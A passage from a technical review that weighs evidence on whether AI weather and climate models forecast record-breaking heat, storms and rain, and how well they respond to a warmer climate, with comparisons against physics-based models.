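Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for the models. Two of the researchers work for Datadog, which developed Toto. The team tested 12 pretrained models on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Newer versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai consistently beat older ones. The researchers conclude that the models have improved, and haven't just become better fitted to the old benchmarks.

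Most of the models also had a larger advantage over a seasonal naive forecast on non-stationary series, which Qiao and colleagues see as a sign that the models can handle changing conditions. But a seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so it adapts poorly to such series, and this explains part of the larger advantage. A series can also be non-stationary without any change in the process that generates it, as a random walk is. Hyndman complains that benchmarks rarely report robustness to structural breaks, and this result doesn't measure it either. A more direct test would compare the models with robust forecasting devices in the weeks after a lasting change, using data from after the models' release.

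## Can AI weather models forecast record-breaking weather?

AI weather models can forecast weather that breaks local records. The newest ones forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based ensemble, at least in the one year that researchers have examined closely. Results are less favourable for extreme wind and rain. One experiment also suggests that an AI model can fail badly on a storm stronger than any similar storm in its training data.

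A physics-based weather model computes the weather from equations of atmospheric motion. These equations still hold when temperatures exceed the record, although the model's approximations for clouds and other small-scale processes may work less well in extreme conditions. An AI weather model is a neural network fitted to about 40 years of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. Nothing in this procedure ensures that it will accurately forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data.

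AI models are very accurate in ordinary weather. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that the AI model GraphCast beat the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. But a model can be accurate without reproducing the physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, show that AI models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors in the starting state, and argue that this is partly why they forecast so well. Because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air, the models learn the average effect of those motions on the weather, without the fast-growing errors that they cause in a physics-based model.

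### The records of 2020

The dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather began in August 2025 with *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues). *Science Advances* published the final version in April 2026 under the title *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into grid cells up to 28 kilometres wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature between 1979 and 2017, the period that most of the AI models had trained on. Any higher reading in 2020 counted as a heat record, so even a mild day in January could be one. They found 162,751 heat records, or about one reading in 1,100, and used the same method to find 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heat wave can produce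 thousands of heat records in neighbouring cells.

They then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES. Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

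The AI models mostly forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. They also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They found the same pattern in 2018 and expected AI ensembles, which train on the same data, to have similar difficulties.

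### An average compared with a single run

Two replies in October 2026 both object that the three AI models and HRES produce different kinds of forecast. An AI model fitted to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES is a single run of a physics-based model and so shows one possible outcome.

Suppose the possible highs for a town in three days' time are 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C, all equally likely, and the record is 41 °C. The average is 39 °C, so a model that forecasts the average will not forecast a record, even though there is a 25% chance of one. A single run is more like a random pick from the four. Over many such days, such runs will forecast a record a quarter of the time, which is as often as records occur.

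This can explain why the AI models forecast too few records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records, but that argument is weaker. On days that reach 42, the average forecast is 3 too low. A random pick from the four is also 3 too low on average, but its root mean squared error is larger, at 3.7. If HRES were just a random pick, it should have had larger errors than the average forecast on record days.

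HRES evidently differs from a random pick from ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble average more than 80% of the time, while a random pick would do so about half the time. This could be because HRES ran at a finer resolution than the ensemble, or because its forecasts were generally warmer.

The fact that the error grows with the margin is also weaker evidence than it looks. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern, because of the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared the models on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

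### Which data count as the truth

HRES's advantage on temperature also depends on the data used to check the forecasts. No thermometer covers a whole grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. One common choice is ERA5, which covers several decades consistently and is what most AI models train on. The other is the starting state of each HRES forecast, which has finer detail but comes from a model that ECMWF keeps changing.

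Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the AI models' forecasts against ERA5 and HRES's forecasts against its own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and checked every model against the same data. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when checked against ERA5, but HRES was the most accurate when all the models were checked against HRES's starting states. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets.

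This doesn't fully refute the original temperature result. Zhang and colleagues had also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted to HRES data. They checked it and HRES against the same HRES starting states, and HRES did better on the records. But the ranking of the models on heat and cold records is clearly less certain than it first appeared.

### Ensembles compared with ensembles

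A fairer test compares forecasts of the same kind. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, and again counted records relative to 1979–2017. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts, because weather services usually correct their forecasts before issuing them.

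| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The temperature was higher than all 50 of the physics-based ensemble's forecasts in about 40% of cases, and higher than all of WeatherNext 2's forecasts in at most 17%. The last column shows the number of records divided by the number expected from the forecast probabilities, so 1 is ideal. Records were about 1.5 times as common as expected from the physics-based ensemble, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were nearly right.

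In London on 19 July 2022, for example, every member of the physics-based ensemble still forecast too low a temperature twelve hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. For Brussels that day, the AI ensembles' forecasts were too high at first but later improved, while the physics-based ensemble's forecasts were too low throughout.

Much of the physics-based ensemble's difficulty with records came from errors it also makes on ordinary days, as the second row of the table shows. Its forecasts of temperature near the ground were too close together and too often too low, and a correction fitted to ordinary days reduced the share of records it missed to the AI ensembles' level. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and its Brier score was still worse than the AI ensembles' scores.

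The results in the table use HRES starting states as the truth. Those states contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. But an earlier version of WeatherGen trained only on ERA5 did best with ERA5 as the truth and worst with the HRES data. AI models therefore seem to learn the peculiarities of their training data along with the weather.

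Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles still did better than the physics-based ensemble, but by less than in the main test. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. Between 50% and 52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. These figures partly reflect the coarseness of all the models, because a station can be much hotter than the average of its grid cell.

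### Far beyond the old record

If AI models have a soft cap, their disadvantage should grow with the distance beyond the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this on forecasts from four AI ensembles, again for 2022 and up to ten days ahead. They measured the distance in standard deviations of the month's highest temperature from year to year. If a place's June record is 38 °C and its hottest June reading has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a distance of 2 means 42 °C. Their main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, averaged over all days, not only those with a record.

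For heat, the four AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew with distance from the old record. In two-day forecasts, they scored 18% to 34% better at the record and 55% to 62% better at a distance of 2. In ten-day forecasts, they scored 2% to 10% better at the record and 26% to 46% better at a distance of 2.

These large gains come mainly from the AI ensembles avoiding false alarms. Only 28 readings in the year were that far beyond a heat record, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heat wave. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they happened, while the AI ensembles forecast them 0.64 to 2.5 times as often. On the 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. This comparison favours the physics-based ensemble because that ensemble forecasts extremes too often,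 so it doesn't prove that there is a cap. But there is little evidence that AI models forecast the most extreme heat well when it occurs.

Van Velthoven and colleagues' finding of too many extreme heat forecasts seems to contradict Wessel and colleagues, who found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few records. The two studies used different grids, thresholds and references. Van Velthoven and colleagues took both the old records and the outcomes from ERA5, whose climate differs somewhat from that of ECMWF's newer model, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the AI ensembles' growing advantage beyond the old record. When they used HRES starting states as the reference, the advantage still generally grew with distance beyond the record. But the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based one at the old record and overtook it only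 further beyond it.

In two-day forecasts of cold, all four AI ensembles scored 34% to 41% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record. At a distance of 2, they still scored 20% to 42% better, and these gains came at least partly from the records that occurred. For those records, WeatherNext 2's average score was about half the physics-based ensemble's (lower is better).

The AI ensembles' results were weakest for wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, but ten days ahead and at a distance of 2, two of those three were about 5% worse. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse than the physics-based ensemble at every distance and lead time.

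### What is left of the original claim

Zhang and colleagues were right that three leading AI models forecast too few records. Their findings on wind also hold up fairly well. A single forecast from such a model is likely to understate the extremes, which matters when it is used to decide whether to issue a heat warning. But the replies undermine the broader conclusion that AI models cannot forecast beyond the historical record, and in particular the expectation that AI ensembles would do no better.

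The replies tested a narrow set of conditions, though. Both used the same year, and one covered only temperature while the other added only wind. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer resolution. Wessel and colleagues conclude only that limits to extrapolation do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. They say their results don't rule out such limits.

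Messori and colleagues still find that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. Their review covers 73 journal articles found in a search on 30 October 2026. It excludes preprints, so it leaves out both replies. Only a handful of the articles deal with record-breaking events, and almost all of those test AI models that produce a single forecast, so the review adds little evidence on ensembles.

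A cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 shows what AI models do well and badly. The temperature in one place fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which helped with the timing but may also have kept them from forecasting what was unusual about this one.

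AI models also depend on physics-based models, so these comparisons are not purely contests between the two. AI models usually start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based model helped to produce, and they learn from reconstructions of past weather made with such models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the data, starting conditions and benchmarks that AI models rely on. In the comparison by Wessel and colleagues, all the ensembles started from ECMWF's estimates, so if a heat wave was already building, the AI models received that information.

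### Storms removed from the training data

A record for one place may be ordinary somewhere else. A temperature of 40 °C is extreme in London but common in much of the world, and a global AI model has trained on data from those places. To test whether a model can forecast weather unlike any it has trained on, researchers have to control what is in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with the AI model FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They prepared five training sets:

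- all the data from 1979 to 2015
- the same data without any moment when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger existed anywhere
- data with the same number of moments removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept
- data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic
- data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific

They trained five copies of the model on each set, 25 in total, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Pressure in the test storms fell below 970 hectopascals, while the second training set contained no pressure below 988 in the tropics.

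The models trained on all the data forecast the storms fairly well, though they underestimated their strength somewhat. So did the models with random gaps in their training data, so a smaller training set was not itself a problem. The models trained without any strong cyclones failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, their forecasts of the storm's pressure all stayed above 980 hectopascals, while almost all the forecasts from the fully trained models fell below 970. If a storm was already very strong when the forecast began, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken, much as the old model in the running example keeps forecasting a return to the old mean.

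Ordinary tests would not have revealed this failure, because the models trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

Models did much better when their training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean. Those trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on all the data. They had evidently learned from Atlantic hurricanes. All the training sets also contained winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from a different source. Performance seems to depend on whether the training data contain a similar kind of storm of similar strength, wherever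 it occurred.

This experiment is stronger evidence about extrapolation than the counts of records, because the researchers changed only the training data. However, it covers only one kind of event and one early AI model that issues single forecasts. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI models because those models learn in a similar way, but nobody has repeated the experiment with a recent ensemble such as WeatherNext 2.

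### Dubai, April 2024

In April 2024, more than a year's worth of rain fell on Dubai in a day. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12-hour rainfall in the ERA5 reanalysis reached 60 millimetres, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide around the city. The highest value there between 1979 and 2020, a period that covers the training data of the AI models in the study, was 33 millimetres.

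Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres of rain in Dubai. Eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 40. FuXi got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33. The two successful forecasts went far beyond anything in Dubai's past. They may not have been extrapolation, though, because the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more.

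Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish extrapolation, in which a model works out a strong event from weaker ones, from what they call translocation, in which it applies what it learned from equally strong events in other regions. They examined which parts of the globe could influence the models' rainfall forecasts for Dubai, and retrained a model partially on altered data. Their analysis supports translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would be a more decisive test, but very expensive. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, so the case shows that AI models can match a physics-based one on a local record, but not that they are better.

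This distinction helps reconcile the other results. An AI ensemble can forecast new heat records well, as in 2022, and an AI model can still fail on storms stronger than any in its training data, if most of the heat records resembled hot weather elsewhere in the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Neither they nor Wessel and colleagues checked how many of the records were new to the whole world, so their results are good evidence about local records but weak evidence about events without any precedent. Sun and colleagues report that AI models also do poorly on events that have precedents but are very rare worldwide, partly because the models have few examples to learn from and partly because neural networks tend to blur small, intense features.

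### Hurricanes

AI models generally predict a hurricane's path well and its strength less well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions. The physics-based ensemble was the best of the three tested that year for only 7% of the storms.

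These scores use only the ensemble members in which the storm appeared. It appeared in 79% of WeatherNext 2's forecasts and 66% of the physics-based ones, so leaving out the other members probably doesn't explain the AI model's lead. Because the study includes only cyclones that formed, it can't show how often each ensemble predicts one that doesn't. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. The two studies used different models, seasons and scores.

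The peak winds in WeatherNext 2's forecasts were too weak for much of the forecast period, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A likely reason is that WeatherNext 2 was trained on ERA5, which is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds and is known to understate them. Its developers later adjusted it to the more detailed HRES data, but its storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. Although its storms were too weak overall, the model nearly reproduced the relation between lower pressure and stronger winds, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the HRES data.

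If AI models underestimate cyclone winds because of their training data, better data should help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Its input was much coarser than that of regional hurricane models, so coarse AI models don't seem bound to underestimate winds. But an average over three seasons is little evidence of how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, the kind of case that the experiment with FourCastNet tested.

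WeatherNext Cyclones can also produce ensembles of up to 1,000 members. An outcome with a 1% chance has only about a 40% chance of appearing in an ensemble of 50, even if the model is perfect, but will almost certainly appear in an ensemble of 1,000. Because AI models need so little compute, they can cover rare outcomes that a physics-based ensemble may miss for lack of members. A larger ensemble doesn't help when the model wrongly gives an outcome zero probability.

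### Heavy rain

The evidence on extreme rainfall is more mixed, and most of it comes from single forecasts and particular regions. In July 2021, a storm in Henan, China, broke the national record for hourly rainfall. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted the rain's location and course over time better than HRES did from a few days ahead. But GraphCast predicted too little total rain, even in forecasts that began as the storm started, and HRES predicted the total more accurately. In Bangladesh, GraphCast had the smallest average error for rainfall one to three days ahead, but it was worse at detecting extreme rain than two physics-based models and gave more false alarms. AI models have also underestimated the rain from typhoons in East Asia.

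Finer detail seems to help. FuXi-Extreme, which adds small-scale features to FuXi's forecasts, detected extreme rainfall better than both FuXi and HRES in global tests. In a separate study over China, a version of FuXi with one-kilometre detail also beat HRES, but all the models, including HRES, underestimated the heaviest rain.

The reference data are a bigger problem for rain than for heat, because rainfall varies so much over short distances. In the Dubai storm, the highest 12-hour average in ERA5 was 60 millimetres. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the gauge at Dubai Airport collected 144 millimetres in 24 hours, and that the highest total in the country was 259.5 millimetres. An AI model that matched ERA5 perfectly would still have forecast far less rain than fell on some neighbourhoods. Training on rainfall estimates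 derived from observations could reduce this gap.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) suggests that an AI model can generate rainstorms more extreme than those it trained on. Researchers trained the model, StormGen, after removing the 96 most extreme storm periods from its data, judged by duration and peak intensity together. These included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave the model the first rainfall of each removed storm and set it to produce an extreme one. It generated 32 possible continuations for each storm. Many went beyond the training data in duration or intensity, and they extended towards the most extreme of the removed storms.

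StormGen's task was easier than FourCastNet's, though their results look like opposites. FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become exceptionally strong, whereas StormGen was instructed to generate extreme storms. StormGen may be useful for working out what a flood defence should withstand, if it also gets the frequency of such storms right. Its result doesn't show that an AI model would have forecast Harvey's rain without training on a comparable storm.

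## Do models built on physics or causes extrapolate better?

Climate models that contain physical equations mostly respond more plausibly to conditions outside the historical record than purely learned models do. But some learned models come close, and physics-based models also have large errors. Statistical models that predict an outcome only from its causes have a weaker record. They often do worse in new conditions than models that use every available predictor.

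The argument for building models on physics or causes is that a correlation holds only while the conditions behind it last. Searches about high school basketball rise and fall with flu as long as flu comes in winter, whereas the conservation of energy holds in any climate. Causal mechanisms survive more changes than correlations do, but fewer than physical laws. For example, cold weather raises electricity demand because people use electricity to heat their homes. This would still hold after a factory opened nearby, but not if everyone switched to gas heating.

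Knowing the mechanism doesn't help much if the mechanism changes. In the running example, the old model had exactly the right formula until the mean jumped, and then a crude rule forecast more accurately.

### Eight AI climate models

AI climate models run for decades, while AI weather models predict particular days. People judge climate models by their averages, trends and response to changed conditions. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups in the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Each model received the observed monthly sea surface temperature and sea ice, and simulated the atmosphere above them.

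The groups trained their models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and ran them through 2024, so the last ten years were a test on new data. The exception was DLESyM, which was trained on data up to mid-2016. The groups also repeated the runs with the whole ocean surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer. For comparison, Henn and colleagues used a physics-based model, GFDL-CM4.

Most of the AI models reproduced the average climate of the past more accurately than GFDL-CM4, as expected, since they had trained on the data used to score them. They also captured most of the effects of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. They reproduced warming trends less accurately, and their results diverged widely with a warmer ocean.

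| Model | Contains equations of motion | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the ocean is 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | yes | captured fairly well | warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | no | captured fairly well | warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | no | captured fairly well | warms, but no more than the ocean |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | no | underestimated | cools |
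| cBottle-1.3 | no | underestimated | cools |
| MD-1.5 | no | underestimated | cools |

Nobody has observed an ocean 4 °C warmer everywhere, so these runs can't be checked against observations. Henn and colleagues compare them with GFDL-CM4 and with earlier studies using physics-based models, in which land warms more than the ocean. Land has also warmed faster than the ocean in the observed record, so a model whose land cools is almost certainly wrong, but it is much harder to tell which of the plausible responses is best.

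The same models that captured the warming after 2014 also showed land warming in the hypothetical runs. With so few models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that testing a model on recent data can reveal something about how well it extrapolates.

NeuralGCM's results support the case for physics, but DLESyM did about as well in these runs without any physical equations. Part of the reason may be that some models need a placeholder for sea surface temperature over land, and DLESyM fills it in from the surrounding oceans. In the warmer runs, its inputs over land therefore rose by 4 °C too, while ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 used a constant that stayed the same. This doesn't explain everything, since ACE2.1 uses no placeholder and still produced cooling over land.

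Earlier work on a single storm found a milder version of the same problem. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, re-ran a destructive 2017 rainstorm in California with temperatures changed to pre-industrial and late-21st-century levels. The AI weather models broadly agreed with a physics-based model that past warming had added 5% to 6% to the water vapour over the area, but they tended to show weaker effects of warming than the physics-based model did, especially in the future climate.

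### Right trends for the wrong reasons

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, November 2026) compared the AIMIP models with a larger set of physics-based ones. According to ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. The middle 90% of runs ranged from 0.63 to 1.06 °C for the physics-based models and from −0.28 to 1.18 °C for the AIMIP models. Across the measures of temperature and moisture, the AIMIP models' range was two to six times as wide as that of the physics-based models. For wind trends, the two ranges were similar.

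*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models' results for the past differ less than those of physics-based models, which seems to contradict this. But the paper looked mainly at monthly values, which vary mostly with the seasons, and the AI models had all learned the seasons from the same data. It also left cBottle and MD-1.5 out of most of the analysis. When the ocean was 2 °C warmer, the variance between the remaining AI models' land temperatures roughly doubled.

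Baxter and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had reproduced a trend without the process behind it. In physics-based models, carbon dioxide and ozone account for the cooling of the stratosphere in recent decades. Most of the AIMIP models also simulated cooling there, although their inputs included neither gas. They had probably learned that the stratosphere tends to be cooler when the ocean is warmer, which has been true only because both changed over the same years.

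The clearest case is cBottle. High above the equator, the winds reverse direction in a cycle of roughly two years. From 1980 to 2014, cBottle's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. In the decade from 2015, which was held out of training, the correlation was −0.1. The model generates each moment separately from the date and the month's ocean temperatures, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was retrieving the winds of its training years from the pattern of ocean temperatures, which is a form of overfitting.

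### Relying on persistence

The weak responses to a warmer ocean may occur partly because AI models learn that the weather in six hours will be much like the weather now. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, explains that they learn this persistence from ERA5. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, such a model will keep the air close to its previous temperature, while a physics-based model will warm it.

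A small example shows why training doesn't correct this. Suppose that the air temperature $a$ and the ocean temperature $s$, both measured as departures from normal, follow

$$a_{t+1} = 0.99\,a_t + 0.01\,s_t,$$

with one step every six hours. If the ocean stays 4 °C above normal, the air will eventually be 0.01 × 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 4 °C above normal too. Now suppose a model learns 0.005 instead of 0.01 for the effect of the ocean. While the ocean is within 1 °C of normal, this changes the next forecast by at most 0.005 °C, far too little to notice among the ordinary errors of weather forecasting. But with the ocean 4 °C warmer, the model's air will settle only 2 °C above normal.

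Developers mostly train these models to predict a few hours or days ahead. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* warns that a smaller error at that range doesn't guarantee a better simulated climate, and suggests choosing between versions of a model by simulating several years with each.

### Carbon dioxide as a clock

A model can learn another shortcut from the steady rise of carbon dioxide. Suppose that over the training years the ocean warms by 1 °C, an index of carbon dioxide rises by 1, and the air warms by 1 °C. A model could fit this record equally well by tying the air's warming entirely to the ocean, entirely to carbon dioxide, or half to each. If the ocean then warms by another 4 °C while carbon dioxide stays the same, the three versions will predict that the air warms by another 4 °C, 0 °C and 2 °C, respectively.

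AIMIP excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs for this reason. A model could also infer the date from carbon dioxide levels and memorise when events such as El Niños happened.

Baxter and colleagues tested the shortcut on ACE2-ERA5, an older model related to ACE2.1 that does take carbon dioxide as an input. With the observed rise in carbon dioxide, the model reproduced the warming over land. With carbon dioxide held constant and the ocean still warming, it produced no warming over land. Physics-based models run with observed ocean temperatures but pre-industrial levels of greenhouse gases and other outside influences still produced about two-thirds of their usual land warming.

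In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) found a remedy. They used versions of ACE trained on output from a physics-based model, SHiELD, instead of ERA5, so they could run SHiELD under any conditions and compare the results. One earlier version had been trained on climates that had fully adjusted to their carbon dioxide levels. When the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, that version's lower atmosphere warmed to the temperature of a fully adjusted climate in about 90 days, although the ocean below was still cold. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warmed only gradually.

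For the new version, they added nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the ocean warmed by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days, the carbon dioxide level changed to a random value between a quarter and four times a central level. The central level was the 1997 concentration in three simulations, and two or four times that in the others. Carbon dioxide was therefore no longer correlated with ocean temperature, which separated their effects, much as random assignment in a medical trial separates a drug's effect from differences in patients' health.

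With the ocean 4 °C warmer, the new model's map of warming typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 °C, whereas an older version had simulated cooling over land. The new model also responded to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide at about the right speed, although it had trained on fewer years of data than either predecessor.

To test whether imposing a physical law would have been enough, Clark and colleagues also trained a version without the random simulations but forced it to conserve energy. This slowed the false response to quadrupled carbon dioxide but didn't remove it. With the random simulations, the model roughly conserved energy without being forced to. In this case, training on data in which the causes varied separately helped more than adding a law to a model trained on misleading data.

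The remedy requires a physics-based model to experiment on, and the result can be only as realistic as that model. Nobody can vary the Earth's carbon dioxide at random, so Baxter and colleagues don't consider this currently practical for models trained on ERA5. The new model also isn't fully reliable over long runs. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, its climate changed abruptly in year 506, and the air near the surface warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. Random variation might weaken the reliance on persistence too. Gavin reports early workshop results suggesting that training on nearly random ocean temperatures helps AI models separate causes from correlations.

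### Hiding inputs and removing the average

Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to improve a newer version of ACE that was trained on ERA5 and received no carbon dioxide data. At each training step, they masked (hid) up to 20 of the model's 43 inputs, chosen at random, to keep it from depending too much on any one of them.

They also tried subtracting the global average surface temperature from all the temperature inputs, giving the network that average as a separate input, and adding it back to the forecasts. The network then mainly has to predict how each place differs from the average. Reversible instance normalisation similarly removes the level of a series.

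The table shows the typical error in global average near-surface air temperature for 2015 to 2024, a period the models had not trained on. The fine-grid results come from one training run per version, and the coarse-grid results are averages of five runs.

| Version | Fine grid | Coarse grid |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.30 °C | 0.51 °C |
| Masking only | 0.51 °C | 0.48 °C |
| Average removed only | 0.40 °C | 0.26 °C |
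| Both | 0.27 °C | 0.17 °C |

On the coarse grid, removing the average halved the error, and masking then reduced it further. On the fine grid, each change alone increased the error, and the two together reduced it only slightly. That small gain could be due to chance, because errors on the coarse grid varied considerably between training runs.

The trend is better evidence that the combination helps on the fine grid. The unchanged model warmed too slowly by 0.30 °C per decade, and the model with both changes by 0.18 °C, which is still a large shortfall. Masking also made forecasts of total water in the atmosphere less accurate after 2014. These results cover a decade in which the ocean was only slightly warmer than during training, so they don't show how the changes would affect the response to 4 °C of warming.

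### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine physical equations with learned components. NeuralGCM, from Google, computes the large-scale movement of the air from equations, and a neural network estimates the effects of smaller processes such as clouds. The equations describe how air carries warmth from the ocean to the land, so the network doesn't have to learn this from the few decades on record.

Of the AI models that Baxter and colleagues compared, NeuralGCM responded to ocean temperatures most like the physics-based models, and all its runs closely followed the observed warming over land. This is good evidence for the hybrid approach, but NeuralGCM is the only hybrid in AIMIP. The runs with a warmer ocean were also judged against a physics-based model, which favours a model built on similar equations. The observed warming after 2014 is a more independent test, and some purely learned models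 also did well on it.

NeuralGCM also fails in ways that its equations didn't prevent. It doesn't reproduce the regular reversal of the winds above the equator, and the changes it simulates in summer winds over Europe are too weak.

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* describes another hybrid, CliMA, which uses learned components mainly where the present climate already covers the conditions expected in future. For example, snow in a warmer world will probably behave like snow that already exists at lower altitudes or latitudes, so a model fitted to today's snow may remain valid. Physical equations keep the total amounts of water and energy correct. CliMA retains more of the physics for clouds, where the present is a less reliable guide to the future.

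Gavin says that hybrid models have advanced more slowly than expected. Most climate models are written in Fortran, an old programming language that is hard to connect to modern AI software. The learned components also crash or produce nonsense more often than the standard ones.

### Predicting from causes

Statisticians have a version of this argument that doesn't require physical laws. A set of inputs $X_S$ is invariant between two environments if the distribution of the outcome given those inputs, $P(Y \mid X_S)$, is the same in both. The direct causes of an outcome are usually invariant in this sense as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome hasn't changed, but its symptoms may not be.

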